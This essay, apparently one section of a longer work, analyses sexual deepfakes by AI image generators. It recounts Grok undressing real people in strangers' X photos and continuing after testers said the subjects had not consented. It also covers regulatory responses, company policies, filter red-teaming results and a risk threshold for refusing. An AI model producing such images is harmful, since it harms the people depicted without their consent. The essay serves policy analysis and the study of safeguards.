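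| AI-image detector | The picture has traces typical of generated images, though false alarms are common | Compression may have removed the traces |
| Human judge | Somebody thinks the face looks generated | The face may be generated anyway, since most people cannot tell |
| Reverse image search | The picture, or one like it, is already online, perhaps with a name or date | It may be a private photograph or a new generated face |
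| Hash matching (StopNCII, Take It Down) | Somebody has reported this image or a near copy | Nobody may have reported it yet, and a new image cannot match |

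## Grok and other generators whose rules turn on whether a person is real

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in other users' photographs. X responded with restrictions that apply only to pictures of real people, and the European Union has since adopted a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent. Some other AI companies ban sexual images more broadly, so enforcing their rules depends less on who is in a picture.

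### How Grok came to undress real people

Grok has a public account on X. A user can mention it in a reply to somebody else's post and ask it to change the picture in that post, without needing the poster's agreement. Grok then posts the result as another public reply.

xAI had offered a preset for adult content since August 2025, the one that produced the video of Taylor Swift. According to Fortune (2026), the problem grew in late December, when Grok apparently began granting large numbers of requests to alter other people's pictures. On 31 December Elon Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported for The New York Times that Grok made more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

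In its first official response, X blamed users and warned that those who prompted Grok for illegal material could lose their accounts or face legal consequences, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) already banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" but had no clause on undressing people. A user could have argued that a picture of a woman in a bikini was not pornographic.

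On 8 January, X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. That reduced the number of images without changing what subscribers could ask for.

On 14 January, X added a restriction that depended on whether the person pictured was real. X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", including for subscribers (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). It also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

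According to RobotDyn's *Elon Musk and Grok’s Daring Adventure in AI Censorship*, Musk wrote that Grok's adult mode could still show bare upper bodies, as R-rated films do, but only those of imaginary adults, not real people. Two pictures could therefore look equally explicit, but Grok would be allowed to make only the one of an imaginary person. X's statement did not explain how Grok would tell real people from imaginary ones.

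The current *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), issued under the company name SpaceXSI, took effect on 14 August 2026. It bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering a real person's image or likeness to show them in an intimate or sexual context. It keeps the older clause on pornographic likenesses but now lists it among violations of a person's privacy or right of publicity. An invented person has neither, so this clause probably also covers only real people. The policy has no specific ban on sexual images of invented adults.

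### What the counts measured

Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, using one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content. The journalists also checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million posts, or about 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 65% as sexualised and extrapolated to a total of just over three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. Its total is higher partly because it included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear.

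Neither count involved checking whether the people were real. The newspaper used models to detect women in general, and the CCDH total does not separate altered photographs from other images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Neither total is therefore a count of sexual deepfakes, though many of the pictures clearly began as photographs of real people.

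In *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, and used Google's Gemini to check each one for a person, revealing clothing and a recognisable public figure. Gemini found a person in 94% of the images and a public figure in 6%. Bouchaud concluded that most of the images probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers.

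The remaining 88% or so of the images showed somebody Gemini did not identify. Gemini's output would have been the same for a private person and an invented one, so the conclusion needs other evidence. Some comes from Bouchaud's separate collection of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to somebody else's post. This fits the reports of people altering strangers' photographs, but the percentages cover all the posts, of which about a quarter or more asked for an image, and Bouchaud did not give separate figures for those.

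*Grok’d*, by the British non-profit Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), examined 1,625 requests for abusive images collected on 7 January and found that 72% concerned images of women. A request to alter the woman in an attached photograph is better evidence that she exists than the resulting image. CIR selected abusive requests, so its figures cannot show what share of all requests were abusive.

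X had better evidence than any of these researchers. When a user asked to change a picture in someone's post, X had the source image, the account that posted it and often a name. The picture might still have shown the poster's friend or an invented face, but X could have investigated, much as the Tokyo court did with the photo books.

A rule that protected only famous people would have missed many victims. Conger and colleagues found that some of the women in the altered pictures were popular influencers, musicians or actresses, while others appeared to be ordinary users of X.

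### Tests after the restrictions

The restrictions had a clear effect on X. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that at the end of December about half of the Grok account's images showed people in revealing clothing, but by 13–14 January fewer than 10% did. Conger and colleagues reported that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Since the women were real in either case, the account appears to have filtered requests by clothing rather than by whether the person was real.

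X did not extend the January restrictions to Grok's own app and website. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It also found deepfakes of political figures, but did not give the share of images that showed real people.

Nine Reuters journalists then tested Grok with photographs. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, Grok continued to produce sexualised images after the journalists warned that the people shown did not consent. The warnings indicated that the people were real and had not consented, so uncertainty about the photographs cannot explain these failures.

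When Grok did not produce the requested image, the reason was often unclear. According to a copy of the Reuters report on LexisNexis, Grok returned error messages, gave no response, or produced pictures of different people who appeared to be AI-generated. It returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven cases. Substituting an invented person would fit a rule that protects only real people, as long as the new face did not resemble the original, but the journalists could not tell whether the substitution was deliberate.

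According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, a reporter for The Verge found that Grok still readily undressed men. The reporter had consented, since he used photographs of himself. But Grok's website did not require an account, so it had no user profile it could use to check that he was the man in the photographs.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED found such images on Grok's website in June 2026. They disappeared after journalists asked about them. In April, X's safety team had said that it prohibited using its tools to undress real people. Famous women should be the easiest people for a system to recognise as real, so these images suggest weak enforcement as well as uncertainty about who is real.

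### What regulators have done

The UK regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties at issue, which include assessing risks before making significant changes to the service, taking appropriate steps to keep users from seeing non-consensual intimate images, and removing illegal content quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

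Ofcom judges a platform's precautions and does not order it to remove particular posts. It therefore does not need to identify every woman in the pictures to find that X failed to assess the risk of Grok's image editing. X still has to decide whether individual images are illegal. For adult deepfakes, that usually includes deciding whether they show a real person.

Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation in October. In September, it had warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

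The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation on 3 February. It is examining how people's personal data came to be used for sexualised images without their knowledge or consent, and whether the companies had the necessary safeguards (ICO, 2026). Only a real person has personal data, so this approach starts with the source image. A photograph of an identifiable woman is her personal data even before anyone alters it.

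The European Commission extended an order requiring X to keep internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. *X marks the spot*, a February briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes, reported an ongoing investigation under the Digital Services Act. The Act regulates online platforms such as X, but AI Forensics pointed out in January that it did not cover Grok's separate website and apps.

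California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced on 14 January that he was investigating whether xAI had broken state law. The investigation is not a finding that it had, and the preservation order only protects evidence.

### The EU ban

The EU responded to the Grok episode by amending its AI Act. According to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*, the European Parliament made a ban on nudification apps a condition of agreeing to the AI Omnibus, a package that simplifies the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* contains the final text. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Prohibited AI Practices* in an online edition of the law, the EU Artificial Intelligence Act.

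The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or showing such a person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. According to the regulation's recitals, which are its explanatory notes, the ban does not affect nude material that depicts no identifiable person. A companion ban on child sexual abuse material applies even to wholly synthetic material.

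The amendment does not define "identifiable" or specify who has to recognise the person. EU data protection law uses the same term for someone who can be identified directly or indirectly, which would include someone identified by a caption or an account name. A regulator would probably start from that definition.

Under the recitals, realism means showing a face, voice or body in a credible, lifelike way, whether or not it fully matches the real person. A picture that shows a woman's body inaccurately can therefore still be covered. This definition is clearer than the American test of whether the image is indistinguishable from an authentic one of her.

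The ban is narrower than the public complaints about Grok. It excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity, so many pictures of women in bikinis fall outside it. The CCDH counted such pictures as sexualised, so its total doesn't measure how many of Grok's images the ban would have covered.

Face swaps are harder to classify. The regulation exempts edits that neither expose more of a person's intimate parts nor change the sexual activity shown, and the recitals give the example of changing a background. Putting another woman's face on an existing sexual video is better read as generating new material of her, because the altered video appears to show her, although the exemption read literally could cover it. An invented face on a real performer's body fits the exemption more easily, and viewers may not be able to identify the performer anyway.

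A company breaks the ban if it supplies a system whose intended purpose is to make this material. It also breaks the ban if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical modification and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. A single accidental likeness of a stranger would be hard to fit into this second case.

The precautions suggested in the recitals include cleaning training data, training models to refuse requests and filtering their output. None of these requires a system to identify faces. A company could comply by blocking all nudity, without deciding whether a person is real. If it wants to offer a tool for making sexual images of real people who agree, it needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

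The ban on using such systems applies to "deployers" who use them to make the prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of that term excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A man at home who makes a deepfake of his colleague would therefore probably not breach this ban, though he might commit a crime under national law, and the company that supplied the tool could still be liable.

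EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, argues that lawmakers rushed the new bans and should have used the Act's existing process for reviewing prohibited practices. That process might have settled who counts as identifiable, but it would also have delayed the bans.

### What other companies' rules depend on

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit non-consensual intimate content. They separately prohibit using someone's photorealistic likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about whether it is authentic. Both rules depend on whether the person is real and has consented. Neither requires the request to name the person or include a photograph.

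OpenAI also treats uploads differently. When it introduced image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, it announced tighter restrictions, especially on nudity, for conversations that contained images of real people. The system can detect that an uploaded picture shows a person. It must still infer whether that person exists, but it can apply the tighter restrictions to every lifelike face.

Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy prohibits using its services to generate sexually explicit content. The ban covers celebrities, private individuals and invented people alike, so it does not depend on whether the user names someone or uploads a photo.

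Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 prohibits facilitating non-consensual intimate imagery, a rule that applies only when the person depicted is real. It also prohibits sexually explicit content made for pornography or sexual gratification, whether or not the person is real. Google allows for exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, so the user's purpose can matter.

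The table compares these rules by what a system can see and what it has to work out.

| Rule | What the system can observe | What it must infer |
|---|---|---|
| X's restriction on editing (January 2026) | An attached picture and the clothing requested | Whether the person is real |
| SpaceXSI's ban on undressing (August 2026) | Sexual or intimate content | Whether the image or likeness is a real person's |
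| OpenAI's ban on non-consensual intimate content | Intimate content and any statement about consent | Whether the person exists and has consented |
| OpenAI's tighter restrictions on uploads | A picture of a person in the conversation | Whether the person is real, unless it treats every lifelike face as real |
| Google's ban on sexually explicit content | Explicit content | Whether its purpose is sexual gratification or falls under an exception |
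| Anthropic's ban on sexually explicit content | Explicit content | Nothing about the person's identity |
| EU ban | Visible intimate parts or sexual activity | Whether the person is identifiable and has consented |

Systems can also misjudge observable features, such as whether a painting is explicit, but the evidence for those is in the picture. When a face is unfamiliar, the picture can't show whether a woman with that face exists or whether she agreed.

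None of these policies is limited to requests that include a name. A system can easily detect a name in a prompt, but it then has to determine whether the name belongs to a celebrity, a classmate or a fictional character.

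## What an AI model should do when it cannot tell

A court deciding whether a sexual image shows a real person can wait for evidence from seized phones and witnesses, and can acquit if the evidence is insufficient. An AI model usually has only the conversation and perhaps an uploaded picture, and must grant or refuse the request within seconds.

A model should refuse to make a sexual image of a child whether or not the child is real, so it does not need to tell which. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, applies the refusal even to written fiction. Anthropic treats child sexual abuse material as a hard constraint on its Claude models, meaning that no instruction can lift the ban. Its guidance says Claude should refuse even a company that claims to need written sexual material about minors to train a detection tool. *Anderegg* does not weaken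 this rule, because a person's right to keep an image at home does not oblige a company to make it. A model should also refuse when it cannot tell whether the figure is an adult.

### Three rules for images of adults

The most cautious rule is to refuse unless the model can rule out a real victim. The best argument for it is that the woman in the picture bears the harm, gets none of the benefit and cannot object, because she does not know about the request. Nobody can reliably withdraw the image once people have copied it, whereas a user who is refused loses only a picture.

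A model can almost never rule out that an image has a real victim. Provenance tools can at most show that AI made an uploaded portrait, and any generated face may resemble somebody. In practice, the cautious rule therefore bans all realistic sexual images of adults, including invented ones. Its supporters can accept that, because no company has a duty to make such images and a ban requires no judgement about anyone's face.

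A more permissive rule is to allow sexual images of invented adults unless something suggests a real person, such as an uploaded portrait, a name, a description that fits only one woman or a remark about a former girlfriend. Adults have a legitimate interest in sexual fiction and art, and nobody can wrong a woman who does not exist. Users also cannot prove that a woman is invented, so a model that required proof would have to refuse every user, honest or not.

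The warning-signs rule fails when a user hides the signs, for instance by describing a woman without naming her.

A model could instead refuse only when it has the knowledge that an offence requires. The argument for this is that legislators have already weighed the interests of users and victims, and a company that refuses lawful requests replaces their judgement with its own. When hundreds of millions of people use a product, company rules that nobody voted for can matter as much as a statute.

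The mental element of an offence determines whom the state may punish. A man who honestly thought a woman was invented may not deserve prison, but the picture can hurt her just as much. If a model had to refuse only when it knew the person was real, a developer could make more images permissible by removing the model's ability to recognise people. The rule would also reproduce the gaps in each country's law. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, it is a crime to publish a forgery or threaten to publish one, so a model that applied only that Act could make a sexual deepfake of a named colleague for a user who promised to keep it private.

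### Law-following AI

The knowledge rule resembles a broader proposal that AI systems should refuse to break the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within legal limits, much as a human employee has no duty to carry out an unlawful order. The paper focuses on future agents that match human experts at any computer task, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. Image generators are far from that central case, but the paper discusses at length how a word like "knowingly" could apply to a machine.

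One obstacle is that the law imposes duties on persons. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to do so, since no law currently applies to either, and therefore proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that concepts such as intent do not transfer straightforwardly to AI, and that legislators may have to amend some laws.

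O'Keefe and colleagues think the obstacle is manageable, because courts already infer what people knew from outward evidence. A court could treat a model as knowing whatever somebody entered into the conversation, and perhaps whatever appeared repeatedly in its training data. It could also read the model's chain of thought, the text some models write while working through a problem, although it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

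On this approach, a user who uploads a portrait and writes that it shows his colleague has given the model the relevant knowledge. If he uploads the same portrait without comment, the model has her face but no information that she is real. But a film star's photographs probably recur in the training data, so a court might treat the model as knowing her face even if the request never mentioned her.

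Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that most participants preferred to attribute to an AI the mental states that best explain its behaviour. If a model reliably produced an actress's likeness from an indirect description of her, this approach would support treating it as knowing what she looks like.

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest leaving out the mental element of an offence. An AI would commit its own version of the offence if it did the prohibited act when a reasonable person, with the same information and abilities, would have expected the harm. This test helps when the facts are uncertain, but its result depends on how many requests the reasonable person considers. If each request has a 0.5% chance of producing a victim, a reasonable person would not expect a victim from a single request but would expect about 5,000 from a million.

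Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and choose its reply as a policy for all of them. This is the better way to apply the test, since a model does answer the same request from many people. Some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one user in a million would use them to harm others.

When the law is unclear, O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent predict how a court would rule. That helps less when the law is clear but the model does not know whether the woman in the image exists. The Goyang court acquitted because prosecutors could not prove that the woman existed, and a model that copied this standard would grant requests whenever a victim was hard to find. O'Keefe and colleagues would not let an agent count on hiding evidence from the court, because hiding evidence does not change whether the conduct is lawful. By the same reasoning,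 a model should not treat an image as harmless just because investigators will probably never identify the woman.

They leave open how much risk of breaking the law an agent may take, though they doubt that the answer is none.

### A threshold for refusing

A simple calculation shows what an acceptable risk might be. Let V be the value of serving a harmless request, H the cost of the harm to a real victim, and p the probability that a request has a victim. If refusing counts as zero, the average value of serving the request is:

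(1 − p)V − pH

This is negative, and the model should refuse, when:

p > V / (V + H)

If the harm is 100 times as large as the benefit, the line is 1/101, or about 1%. If it is 1,000 times as large, the line is about 0.1%.

Suppose the harm of a picture with a victim is 100 times the benefit of a harmless one, and 0.5% of requests have a victim. Under the rule, the model should grant these requests. A million granted requests would produce 5,000 victims and 995,000 harmless pictures, and the total harm would equal the benefit of 500,000 harmless pictures. The rule would require refusal only if the harm were more than 199 times the benefit.

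Such numbers are realistic for a large service. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's image tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). If one in every 10,000 images made by a service of that size were a realistic sexual image of an adult, it would make 300,000 of them a week. If 0.5% of those showed a victim, that would be 1,500 images a week.

The calculation requires a value for p. Research on detectors, face matching and identity leakage does not measure it, because it depends mainly on what users want. It also depends on the rule itself. If 10,000 people who want a picture of someone they know hear that the service grants such requests and join its million existing users, the share with a victim rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%, which is above the threshold.

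The harm, H, also varies between victims. An accidental likeness that one stranger sees and deletes does far less damage than a deepfake made to circulate among a woman's colleagues. Requests aimed at a particular woman are more likely to produce a victim, and they are also likely to hurt her more.

A harmless user's loss from a refusal, L, depends on what the model offers instead, and the threshold for refusing becomes L / (L + H). Suppose a user uploads an invented portrait, and the service offers to generate a new figure from a description. If he values that picture at four-fifths of the one he wanted, L is 0.2V, and the threshold falls from about 1% to 0.2%.

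### Whether users' benefit can justify the harm

The threshold rule weighs small benefits to many users against serious harm to a few other people. Some would reject this whatever the numbers, because a woman's consent is hers to give and a stranger's enjoyment does not compensate her. People accept a similar trade-off when they build a new road knowing that it will eventually kill somebody, but most people who bear the risks of roads also use them. Most women who appear in sexual deepfakes have never wanted anything from the generator.

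If no risk were acceptable, nobody could make a realistic sexual image of any adult, since every face might resemble someone. It is more workable to distinguish using a particular woman's picture from producing her likeness by accident. Justice Yamaguchi drew on a similar idea in the Tokyo case when he wrote that the law protects a child's interest in not being used. For adults, this means a service should never risk acting without a woman's consent when a request starts from her photograph or name, however many other users would benefit. The threshold would apply only to accidental likenesses that remain after the service has taken reasonable care.

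This is more convincing than applying the threshold to everything, because a man who uploads a photograph of a woman has chosen her, whereas people who build a road don't choose who will die on it.

### Four requests

The table shows how the rules would treat four requests for a realistic sexual image on a service that otherwise allows adult content.

| Request | Cautious rule | Warning-signs rule | Knowledge rule |
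|---|---|---|---|
| An uploaded portrait of a stranger | Refuse | Refuse, because the portrait is a sign | Probably allow if the user gives no information about her |
| An uploaded portrait that the user claims is of himself or herself | Refuse without proof | Refuse unless the service can confirm consent | Allow if the claim is believable |
| A text description that names nobody | Refuse | Allow if the description is general | Allow |
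| A result that unexpectedly resembles a celebrity | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold if the system recognises the celebrity |

The uploaded stranger is the easiest of these cases. In the earlier hypothetical example about portraits that users called AI-generated, 30% of the portraits that a perfect detector confirmed were AI-generated still showed real women. Even if the true share were 30 times smaller, it would still reach the 1% line. Under the knowledge rule, a user who says nothing about the woman gets a picture that a more candid user would be refused, which is a good reason to reject that rule.

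OpenAI's *Model Spec* lets models transform some sensitive material that users supply, on the assumption that the users have the right to supply it. The exception does not let models add new prohibited content, so it would not cover turning an ordinary portrait into a sexual image.

When a user claims to be the person in the portrait, that person is almost certainly real, but the user may be someone else. If the claim is true, there is no victim. But anyone can make it, and if two claims in 100 were false, the risk would be about twice the 1% threshold. OpenAI faces the same problem with political persuasion. Its models should not tailor political arguments to a user who asks to have their own mind changed, because anyone could pretend to be the person they want to manipulate.

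A service could ask for an identity document and compare its photo with live video of the user. This would stop most impostors, though it could miss an identical twin or someone acting under pressure. Without such a check, the model should refuse.

The rules disagree most about a description that names nobody. If it gives only an age, a build and a hair colour, it fits thousands of women, and the request gives no reason to think the user has one of them in mind. Identity leakage is still possible but seems unlikely for a woman with few photographs online. A service that permits adult content can reasonably grant the request.

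The model should refuse, even without knowing the person's name, if the description includes a job, a small town and a distinctive tattoo, which together may fit only one woman. It should also refuse if the user keeps correcting the face as though comparing it with someone.

When a generated picture accidentally resembles a celebrity, the system can notice the resemblance only after it has made the picture. A harmless user loses very little if the system discards it and tries again with a different face. If that loss is 1% of V, the threshold falls to about 0.01%, so even a modest resemblance justifies another attempt. The system should tell the user that it withheld a picture, but it does not need to name the celebrity.

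This protection works for celebrities because a system can learn their faces. It does not protect a private woman whom the picture resembles by accident unless she has enrolled in a gallery that the service searches.

### Declining uploads and checking results

The simplest compromise is to refuse sexual edits to any lifelike person in an uploaded image. The service then does not have to decide whether the person exists or search for their face. A user who uploads a portrait of an invented person cannot edit it this way, but can start again from a written description.

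Another option is to check the finished picture before showing it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers a release from September 2026, describes checks at several stages. One model screens the request, another examines the uploaded picture together with the prompt to catch malicious edits, and a final check can block the result. OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce prohibited images. For sexual content, 89.1% of attempts with its Sunburst model ended in a blocked image, 10.4% produced a safe one, and 0.52% produced a prohibited image that a user would have seen. The previous version let through 2.07%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

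These figures cover sexual content in general, so they do not measure how well the system protects real people. OpenAI grouped compromising depictions of real people with religious satire and other subjects, and 1.64% of attempts in that category got through. A check on the generated image can detect nudity, but it has the same difficulty with an unfamiliar face as a check on the upload. For private individuals, checking the generated image therefore works best as a backup to a rule about uploads.

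### Why asking the user settles little

A model could also ask the user whether the person is real and has consented, but this helps little if dishonest users give the same answer as honest ones. Suppose that 1,000 users each upload a portrait, and 100 of the portraits show a real woman who has not consented. If five of those 100 users admit it, the model can refuse them, but 95 of the remaining 995 portraits still show a real woman who has not consented. The risk falls only from 10% to about 9.5%.

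Asking is still worthwhile in a few cases, because it may make a thoughtless user stop, and a false answer is useful evidence if police later investigate. The model should always refuse after an admission, which Grok did not do when Reuters journalists told it that the people in their photographs had not consented.

Under Anthropic's guidance, a user who lies to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for the harm. Claude may still decline a request if the harm would be serious enough if the user's claim were false, even when this user is honest. That policy suits sexual deepfakes because blaming the user doesn't undo the harm to the person depicted.

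### Needless refusals

Refusals also have drawbacks. In February 2025, OpenAI relaxed its rules on sexual and violent content as a move away from "AI paternalism" (Fortune, 2025), and permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts. Its October 2025 *Model Spec* said that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode", and that OpenAI would take a hard line against sexual deepfakes. Anthropic tells Claude never to regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

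A strict rule about images need not restrict most fiction. A sexual story about an invented woman doesn't give anyone a convincing picture of a real one, so a model that refuses to edit photographs has no reason to refuse the story. Pictures of invented adults are a harder case, and the cautious rule would forbid them entirely. That would be a loss to artists and to adults who want such images, and it is the main reason to prefer the warning-signs rule for text descriptions.

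Automated checks also block lawful pictures by mistake. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that the company's API repeatedly rejected finished images as sexual even though ChatGPT would produce them. One complaint does not show how common such mistakes are. Outsiders cannot tell from OpenAI's system card either, because it reports how many prohibited images got through but not the rate of needless refusals.

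The threshold rule could also make refusals unfair. If men made more abusive requests than women, a model that estimated risk from the user's sex would refuse honest men more often than honest women. Lawfare warns that law-following AI could similarly learn to treat sex as a sign of criminal intent, which may break discrimination law. A service can avoid much of this unfairness by judging the request and ignoring who the user seems to be.

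A consenting adult, such as a performer who wants new images of herself, has to prove her identity and consent, while a user who wants images of an invented woman may have to prove nothing. This burdens the performer, but an impostor would upload the same photographs she would, so the photographs alone cannot show who is asking.

### The privacy cost of checking

A service that tried to reduce needless refusals by identifying everyone in its users' pictures would have to scan the faces of people who never consented. OpenAI forbids customers to use its services for facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and a developer should be equally reluctant to build one for its own checks. Refusing all sexual edits of people in uploaded pictures avoids this problem, because the system only has to detect that a picture contains a person.

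Verified consent is harder to reconcile with privacy. The service would hold identity documents linked to sexual images, and a leak could expose the people who had followed the rules. It could delete the documents after checking them, but might then struggle to prove consent if someone disputed it. A service that cannot protect these records should not offer the option.

### Users who go elsewhere

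If one model refuses a request, the user can try another, including generators that run on their own computer without restrictions. This doesn't change the threshold for refusing if harmful and harmless users are equally likely to get their pictures elsewhere. For example, if nine in ten of each group do, a refusal prevents only a tenth of the harm and deprives harmless users of only a tenth of the benefit, so the threshold stays at about 1%.

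The objection is stronger if people who want a deepfake are more determined than other users. If nine in ten of them go elsewhere and no harmless user does, the threshold rises to about 9%. That would be a reason to grant more text requests, but it would hardly justify granting requests that include an uploaded portrait of a stranger if around 30% of such portraits show real women.

Many users may not be that determined. Grok's image output surged after Elon Musk shared his bikini picture. Publicity explains part of the surge, but the surge also suggests that many people who would not have looked for such a tool will use one that is in front of them.

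Being less harmful than other tools is also a poor standard of care. According to Lawfare, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed calling an AI's conduct unreasonable if it causes injury more often than all the people and AI systems engaged in the same activity. For sexual edits of strangers' photographs, that comparison would include apps built to undress people, so a generator could cause injury less often than those apps and still harm a great many people.
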